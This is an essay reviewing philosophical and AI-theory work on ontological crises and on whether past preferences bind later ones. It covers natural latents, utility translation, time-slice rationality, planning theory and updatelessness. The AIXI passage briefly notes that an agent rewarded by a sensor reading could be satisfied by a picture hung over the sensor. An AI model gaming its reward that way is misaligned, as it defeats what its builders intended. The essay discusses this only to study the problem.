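Some concepts can carry over to a new model without anyone having to choose a map between the old model and the new one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the first agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's variable is.

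Take two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium, and let the first agent's hidden variable be temperature. It meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one region tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the temperature from either region alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent, and they prove that it always translates. Each region contains the information about temperature, so any other variable that fully explains the connection between the regions must contain it too. They also prove that no other kind of variable is guaranteed to translate. The second agent could use the state of either region as its hidden variable, since each trivially explains the connection. The first agent's concept is therefore guaranteed to translate only if each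 region alone is enough to determine it.

This result could help an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature. If its new model meets the conditions, each state of that model determines a temperature, and the agent can apply its old utility function to that temperature. This requires the agent to still care about temperature, which the theorem doesn't guarantee because it is about concepts, not utilities.

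Natural latents don't always exist. The theorem also requires the two models to agree in their predictions, and an agent often replaces its model because the old predictions were wrong. For example, getting from the left end to the right end takes three steps in the four-place corridor and four in the five-place corridor. But the models need to agree only about some pair of observations, so parts of an old model may carry over even when others don't.

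### Utility defined on observations or on propositions

An agent could avoid translation if its utility function never referred to hidden states. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed, tries to maximise the sum of the numbers it receives through a reward channel, which it can calculate in the same way whatever model it adopts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises this approach by replacing AIXI's total reward with any continuous utility function.

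De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for what an agent's builders want it to do in the world. If the corridor agent's goal were to receive the reading "right end", the goal would still apply after the agent discovered a fifth place, but someone could satisfy it by hanging a picture of the right-hand wall in front of the sensor. A goal involving one of the middle places would have to refer to a history of movements, since these places produce the same reading. When writing the goal, the programmer would then have to choose between "two steps right of the left end" and "one step left of the right end", which is the same choice as before, made earlier and by someone who may not know that it matters.

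Agents that learn their own way of dividing the world into states face a related difficulty. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup argue that such agents need a principle besides maximising reward. They propose coherence, which they describe as a "resonant coupling between the agent and the environment", but leave most of the theory for later.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines the goal in terms of the environment and states it as a specification, which the agent matches to whatever model it learns. For example, utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to find the parts of its model that fit "John Smith" and "healthy". The paper acknowledges that a specification may match nothing. It could also match too much, as "the third place" does in the longer corridor.

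*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions the assumption that an agent needs a utility for every complete physical state of the world. In Jeffrey's framework, an agent values propositions, which don't have to be built up from complete worlds. The robot could keep valuing "there is a coin on the carpet" after learning particle physics, even if it couldn't tell which arrangements of particles contain a coin.

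This removes an unreasonable demand, but the robot still has to connect its old propositions with its new ones. If it predicts the results of its actions in terms of particles, it needs to know how likely each result is to include a coin on the carpet. These conditional probabilities serve as a translation map. Unlike de Blanc's numbers, they are real beliefs, because the robot still believes coins exist. A reviewer of the post agrees that the problem of ontology is real, but finds only a hint of a solution in the post. A full solution would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how observations change their desirability.

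### When the valued thing doesn't exist

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* starts with discoveries about what something consists of, such as learning that coins consist of particles, rather than discoveries that something doesn't exist. For example, people who value warmth in the outside world for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop valuing it, or that warmth was this motion all along and value it as before. The article recommends the second response as a default, so that if X turns out to consist of Y, people feel about Y as they felt about X.

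Arbital doesn't claim that rationality requires this. A person who has stopped caring about warmth is consistent and doesn't want to start again, and a person who values moving particles is equally consistent. So someone who is still confused can't use coherence alone to choose between the two. The article appeals instead to the intuition that it wouldn't be sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

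Sometimes the new model contains something similar to the old object but no exact match. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and then accepts Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. He no longer has a single "future self" to care about. The essay suggests that a reasonable egoist would start to place some value on the experiences of people who are partly him, which resembles the 0.496 for the new third place. But he could just as coherently decide to care only about people above some threshold of similarity.

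When nothing in the new model matches the old object, the closest counterpart can be a bad substitute. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Arbital gives the example of someone who had come to believe that this fluid was what made warmth good, and who now looks for the thing most like it, perhaps electricity. It would make more sense to ask what their original liking for warmth was a response to. Similarly, the headache sufferer might decide that urea is the nearest thing to a toxin, since it builds up in the blood and the kidneys flush it out. But a low level of urea is no substitute for feeling well, which is presumably what they wanted.

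An agent whose theory turns out to be mistaken can return to a simpler preference if it held that preference before the theory. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a medieval engineer who wants to eradicate disease, believes that witches cause it, and builds a machine to eliminate witches. No law connects witches to bacteria as physics connects heat to the motion of particles, so the goal of eliminating witches can't be translated into a goal about bacteria. The engineer can return to the aim of reducing disease, but the machine can do so only if he also gave it that aim. If its only goal is to minimize the number of witches, it can correctly conclude that there are none and that it has nothing left to do.

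*Ontological Crisis in Humans* treats losing faith in God as a mild ontological crisis, because only the number of gods changes and the rest of the old model stays in place. A commenter on the post pointed out that the effect on a person's choices may still be large. Someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else rarely has reason to consult their other preferences. Once they stop believing in God, all their choices depend on those other preferences, which they may never have thought through.

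*which values are stable under ontology* includes the view that such discoveries never harm our values. On this view, a former believer really valued something that exists, such as a sense of purpose, or valued an accurate picture of reality and thought God was part of it, and can now pursue these things directly. Every preference change that follows model replacement would then be a derived one. This is often true, and one can sometimes check by asking believers what they would want if they turned out to be wrong. But some would answer that they wanted to please God and didn't much care how it felt, so a sense of purpose would be a new thing for them to want.

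## Whether an agent's earlier preferences have any authority over its later ones

On New Year's Day, the headache sufferer promised themselves to live on juice for the first weekend of every month that year. In June, with six fasts still to go, they stopped believing in toxins. The promise needs no translation, because juice and weekends appear in both world-models. But they no longer have the preference for fewer toxins that made the promise seem sensible. No trader stands to profit if they quit, so any reason to keep fasting must be something other than the threat of exploitation.

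A promise to a friend is binding until the friend releases the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to themselves is both parties, and can apparently release themselves at any time. So it's unclear why a promise they made to themselves in January would bind them in July, unless what they wanted in January still has some authority.

### Rationality at a single moment

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that all requirements of rationality are synchronic. A time-slice is a person at one moment, and his view has two parts:

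- Synchronicity: what attitudes you ought to have now does not directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Earlier attitudes can still matter indirectly, for instance by leaving you with a memory.

The obvious difficulty is that fickleness looks irrational. Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who believes in one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt hold just as many different views, but they don't seem irrational. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. On this account, the physicists would have to agree too if they shared all their evidence,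 so the examples don't show that people must agree with themselves over time but not with each other.

This explanation relies on what Hedden calls Uniqueness, the principle that a body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Someone who always believes what their present evidence supports will then have fairly steady beliefs. If they never forget anything, their beliefs will change as conditionalisation requires, even though no rule refers to their earlier beliefs. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, describes this general strategy as replacing diachronic norms with synchronic rules that mimic them over time.

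One of Hedden's two main arguments for his view uses puzzles about personal identity. In one such puzzle, a machine in New York scans a woman and destroys her body, and two exact copies of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But what the Los Angeles copy should believe about physics depends only on her evidence. Conditionalisation ties her beliefs to the original woman's only if they are the same person, so it makes what she should believe about physics depend on an irrelevant question.

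The other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind. Hedden borrows an example from Arntzenius in which a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, its guardians will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains when she arrives. If she goes by the mountains, she is rightly certain of her route on the way, but she should be only 50% confident of it once she arrives, because she would have the same apparent memories either way. She has learned nothing new, so conditionalisation would keep her certain.

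Both arguments are about beliefs, and the first is less convincing for promises. Suppose the original woman had promised to repay a loan. Whether the copy in Los Angeles owes the money may well depend on whether she is the same person. Identity has no bearing on which theory of physics is true, but it may be relevant to what someone has committed herself to. The argument about perspective applies better to promises. If the headache sufferer had completely forgotten the promise, it would be odd to call them irrational for eating breakfast on the first Saturday in July.

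Hedden's reply to exploitation arguments includes a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma and, in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), an account of what a person's options are. Her options must be things she can do and believes she can do, and what they are must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Hedden concludes that her only options are the decisions she can make now. She can't make July's decision in January, so "promise, then quit" was never one of her options. On this view, her individual decisions, but not the sequence they form, can be rational or irrational.

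### From beliefs to preferences

Hedden extended this view to preferences in a book, *Reasons without Persons*. As Lenman explains in *Reasons without Humans* (2017), Hedden rejects the rule that ultimate preferences, which rank complete possible worlds, should never change. One of his examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age. The gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept his money. Hedden argues that stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful, but that people who lack them aren't irrational.

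Hedden still limits what the nobleman may prefer. He defends a version of Uniqueness for preferences, according to which a given body of evidence makes exactly one set of ultimate preferences rational. He favours an even stronger version, in which the same set is rational whatever the evidence. He argues that people can in principle know which worlds are better without relying on experience, and that an ideally rational agent would be certain of everything knowable in this way.

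If Hedden is right, rationality restricts fundamental preference change more than most diachronic norms would. On his view, the nobleman's ultimate preferences must have been mistaken in youth, in old age or both, but the earlier ones have no special authority. If his youthful liberal preferences were mistaken, he was right to become conservative and should have done so sooner.

Lenman finds Hedden's argument for this claim "breathtakingly quick", and doubts that there are any interesting facts about value that don't depend on human nature and human society. He also points out that complete possible worlds are too large for anyone to think about, so real people don't have ultimate preferences. In another objection, he imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random, and happens to get every one right. She meets Hedden's requirements at every moment,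 but it is hard to call her rational when she has never reasoned about anything.

Someone could reject the uniqueness of rational preferences and keep Synchronicity. Preferences could then change freely, as long as they were coherent at each moment. Sarah Moss, who also defends a time-slice view, is willing to accept much of this. She observes that we often forgive people who lose money through a change of heart. We are harshest when the change is quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic, and Moss suggests these are signs that the person hasn't really changed their mind.

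On both versions, having made the promise does not in itself give the headache sufferer a reason to fast in July. They should consult their current evidence and preferences (or, for Hedden, the preferences they ought to have now), and if these favour breakfast, they should eat it.

### Why quitting can look irrational

If there are no diachronic norms, it is puzzling that some changes of mind seem so foolish. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) offers an explanation based on two imaginary game shows.

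In the first example, one box contains a skiing holiday and another contains a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in either box and, moments later, choose which box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in that box. Then you think how much fun skiing would be and take the skiing box instead, missing out on the $50 you could have had with it.

In the second case, one box contains a ranch holiday and the other a cruise, but you don't know which is which. You prefer the ranch, and everyone knows there is a five-in-six chance that it's in box B, so you put the voucher there. The host then reveals that the ranch is in box A, and you take box A. You have again lost $50, but nobody would call you irrational.

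Your choices made sense at each step in both games, though in the first game this is true only if, when you placed the voucher, you thought your preference was at least as likely to last as not. Doody thinks the difference is that you could have hidden your loss in the first game. If you had taken the beach holiday, the audience would have thought that your tastes were steady and that you got what you wanted. In the second game, everyone could see that you had lost your bet, whichever box you took.

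According to Doody, people have a deep desire to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about themselves. We depend on cooperation, and people with unstable preferences or a record of lost bets don't look like good partners. We have internalised this desire so thoroughly that it affects us even when nobody is watching. Taking the skiing holiday frustrates that desire, so it may be irrational by the ordinary synchronic standard of doing what best serves one's present desires.

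Doody considers an alien that changes its mind in the first game. This would also seem irrational, even though the alien has no interest in its reputation. He replies that our judgements of rationality developed to help us get on with each other, so we shouldn't trust them about aliens. He may be right, but this reply protects his theory from what would otherwise be a counterexample. One of his own predictions is a better test. Suppose that, in the second game, only you had evidence about where the ranch was, and nobody else knew which holiday you preferred. You could then hide your loss by going on the cruise, and Doody predicts that you would feel some pressure to do so. People who feel no such pressure have a reason to doubt his explanation.

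He names three things that weaken the pressure: high stakes, a long time between the decisions, and a choice that changes what kind of person one is. All three appear in Sartre's story of a student who must choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. In Doody's version, he joins the army, completes his training and then goes home. We don't usually call him irrational, though he would have done better to stay at home from the start.

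The headache sufferer has little at stake, and after six months they can tell a flattering story in which they gave up the fasts because they had learned some physiology. They would probably feel more pressure to continue if they had announced the fasts to all their friends and given up after one weekend. Even then, their desire for a good story would give them a reason to keep drinking juice, but not to keep wanting to, just as a contestant who goes to the beach to save face would still rather be skiing.

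### Plans and resolutions

Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), gives the past a larger role. People have limited time for thinking and need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so they settle some questions in advance and fill in the details later. An agent that reopened every question at every step would spend all its time deliberating. If Ines intends to spend a weekend in Bergen, she shouldn't also plan to be in Seville that weekend, she needs to book a flight in time, and she should treat the choice of city as settled unless something important comes up. Bratman holds that intentions differ from desires in this respect.

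The norm of stability applies mainly to habits of reconsidering. A good habit serves a person well over the long run, and following it can be rational even when she would have changed her plan if she had reconsidered. Ines may reasonably go to Bergen without checking whether Seville has become slightly more attractive.

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) applies this idea to resolutions, which are intentions people form partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. Holton emphasises that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A smoker who has resolved to quit may come to think, at a party, that one more cigarette is a good idea. If she reconsiders her resolution then, she will smoke, but she can remain rational by not reconsidering it. Like resolute choice, this allows an earlier decision to shape a later one, but Holton doesn't ask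 her to reconsider and then act against her conclusion.

He also thinks people should be ready to reconsider a resolution when circumstances have changed so much that it no longer serves its purpose. The headache sufferer's promise was meant to survive hunger, so hunger on a Saturday morning is a bad reason to reopen it, but finding out that there are no toxins to flush is a good one. Once they reconsider, the planning theory doesn't require them to continue, unless the fasts have some other purpose, such as practising self-control. They should be a little suspicious if their doubts about toxins arise only when they are hungry.

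Some critics of Hedden hold that rationality requires at least some diachronic norms. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans over time. Ines may do nothing wrong on any particular day by not yet having a flight to Bergen, but she does go wrong if she never books one. Hlobil (2015) argues in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that there are norms for reasoning, and that these govern how one changes one's attitudes over time. If both arguments succeed, Synchronicity is false. But the norms they support don't favour old preferences. Someone can reason well from a new desire, and someone who has just decided to go to Seville instead has to fill in the details of that plan.

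The planning theory defends stable plans. It is most useful to people whose preferences change, since a smoker who never wanted another cigarette would not need a resolution. Stable preferences make planning easier, which is one of Grüne-Yanoff's reasons for conservatism, but people who reliably follow through on their plans can cope with many changes of taste. Ines can give up opera for ballet and still meet her friends wherever she has agreed to.

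It is also debatable whether rationality requires these habits of keeping to plans or whether they are just useful, as Hedden thinks. The best reply to his comparison with memory is that people keep to plans, whereas forgetting happens to them, so we can ask someone why she abandoned her plan and expect a reason. But a new preference is often a good reason, particularly if she had time to think about it and nobody was relying on her.

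### Wanting to be steady

One might also defend steadiness by arguing that it helps people get what they want. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) examines whether instrumental rationality, which requires taking the best means to one's ends, can justify the standard rules of decision theory. These include having complete and transitive preferences and always choosing what one most prefers. She concludes that it can justify them only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

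Thoma's argument depends on what counts as an end. Decision theorists usually judge an agent's choices by its preferences between whole outcomes. Thoma thinks we should judge choices by more basic desires for particular features of outcomes, such as rest or company. On her view, an agent's ranking of outcomes can misrepresent what it desires.

Thoma criticises a common argument for resisting temptation. Some philosophers say that a person who faces a series of temptations does better by her own lights with a strategy of sometimes acting against her preferences, and that rationality therefore requires her to adopt one. Thoma replies that this argument fails if preferences between outcomes are the standard of rationality, and is almost always unnecessary if they are not.

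Ines plans at six to leave the party at ten, but at ten she prefers to stay until two. If we judge her choice at ten by her preferences between outcomes at that time, she should stay. Suppose instead that we judge it by her more basic desires, and that all evening she has wanted to see her friends and to be fresh for her hike. If these desires haven't changed, and the music has only made staying look better than it is, leaving serves them better, and she can leave for that reason without any special strategy. But if the party has made her care less about hiking, her present desires may favour staying, and the fact that she cared more at six doesn't change that.

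Thoma makes a similar criticism of money pumps. Losing money for nothing usually frustrates a person's basic desires, but the job candidate with cyclic preferences can avoid the loss without giving up those preferences. He could act against them at one crucial trade, or change them briefly and then change them back. Thoma thinks the best case for giving up the cycle treats preferences as dispositions to choose. Both strategies make the candidate's dispositions unstable, so if he wants them to be stable, he has a reason to give up the cycle instead.

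Of the arguments in this debate, this one comes closest to supporting stable preferences as well as stable plans. If a preference is a disposition to choose, then wanting stable dispositions is wanting stable preferences. Many people probably do want this to some degree, because it makes them easier to rely on. But the support is only as strong as the desire. If Ines would rather let her tastes change, it gives her no reason to resist her new love of ballet.

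A change of world-model also makes it harder to say what it means to stay steady. Until June, the headache sufferer was disposed to drink juice on certain weekends and to do whatever seemed likely to prevent headaches. These dispositions used to lead to the same actions, but now they conflict. Someone who wants to stay steady can keep either one, and has to decide which matters more to them.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

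*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2019) proposes that a person decide by assigning a weight to each of her past, present and future selves. She uses these weights to average the selves' utilities for each outcome, then chooses the option with the highest expected average, given her present probabilities.

Suppose a woman is choosing between settling down and travelling. She wanted to settle down when she was younger and would now rather travel, but she expects to want a settled life again later. She gives her past preferences a weight of 0.1, her present ones 0.6 and her expected future ones 0.3.

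| | Past self (0.1) | Present self (0.6) | Future self (0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle down | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| Travel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.6 |

She should travel, although two of her three selves would rather settle down. With these utilities, her present self's preference determines the choice whenever that self's weight is more than 0.5.

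This calculation depends on comparing utilities between selves, which the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects to. The comparison has the same problem of scale as averaging Ines's possible tastes in opera and ballet. If we write her future self's utilities as 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, settling down scores 2.0 and travelling scores 1.9, so she should settle down.

One might put an agent's preferences at different ages on a common scale by finding something she values equally at every age. If the difference between a good night's sleep and a bad one matters as much to her at sixty as at twenty, it could serve as the unit. But we have to assume that it matters equally, because her preferences at each age can't show this. The assumption is hardest to defend when her values have changed the most, which is also when she most needs the method.

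Another problem is that if the woman chooses the weights herself, she can set her past self's weight at zero, and averaging gives her no reason not to. Any obligation she may feel to a younger self who saved for years to give her this choice looks more like a matter of gratitude than a requirement of coherence, and she would presumably owe the same to a parent who had done the saving.

The headache sufferer's choice also depends on what counts as the past self's utility. Suppose that, for one weekend in July, every self values eating normally at 0. The present and future selves value a weekend on juice at −1, because it is unpleasant and achieves nothing. In January the sufferer would have valued it at 10. With the same weights as before, the average for the juice weekend is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.1, which is higher than 0, so they should fast.

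This result is hard to accept, because the 10 came mostly from a false belief. Pettigrew's method averages utilities for outcomes and leaves beliefs to the present self, so the sufferer should ask how much their January self would have valued a weekend of juice that did nothing for their headaches. If the answer is −1, all three selves prefer breakfast. But if in January they also wanted a body free of toxins for its own sake, they have to translate that desire into the new model before entering it in the table, and giving weight to past preferences doesn't settle how to translate them.

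The method also doesn't determine which later preferences a person may have. It takes her future utilities as given and helps her choose now. If she travels and never comes to want a settled life, her prediction was wrong, but she hasn't violated any rule about how her preferences should develop. The method would also count a brainwashed future self's preferences, unless she had a separate reason to give that self no weight.

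### Judging an old policy again

A proposal from an internet forum about AI safety deals with commitments that an agent made before its awareness grew. It concerns "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that looked best from some starting point instead of choosing again after each observation. Such agents can have an advantage when others can predict what they will do.

The proposal's example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver can each swerve or drive straight on. The other driver moves first and can predict how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if neither does and they crash. An ordinary opponent will swerve if he predicts that Alice will drive on no matter what he does, so she commits herself to driving on.

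Then, to Alice's surprise, her opponent drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve. A closed-minded agent would keep to its policy and risk a crash. Under "open-minded updatelessness", Alice instead asks what probability $p$ she should have given to such drivers at the start if she had thought of them, and which policy would then have been best. The expected utility would have been −10$p$ for always driving on and −1 for swerving whenever the opponent drives on. If $p$ is more than 0.1, she swerves.

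Alice still judges her policy from the starting point, but with a better list of possibilities. This differs from ordinary updating, in which she would choose afresh once her opponent had driven on. She would then swerve whatever $p$ was, because swerving gives her −1 and driving on gives her −10.

But an ordinary opponent can exploit Alice. If he knows how she thinks, he can drive on just to make her aware of drivers who never swerve, and she will give way. One critic on the forum argued that agents would then compete to influence each other's awareness, as they might otherwise compete to commit first. The proposers answered that Alice would have chosen to swerve anyway if she had been aware of such drivers from the start. In their view, a policy that is best given everything she has now thought of is worth the risk of exploitation.

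Under this proposal, the agent's starting point keeps its authority, but the opinions the agent held then do not. The headache sufferer would ask what they should have promised in January if they had known what they know now. Perhaps they should have promised to cut down gradually on coffee. In that case, they can drop the fasts and may have a reason to start cutting down.

But to answer this question, they have to know what would have been promised with better information. The proposal has a rule for revising an agent's probabilities but not its utilities, so it can't help with a desire they haven't yet translated into the new model.
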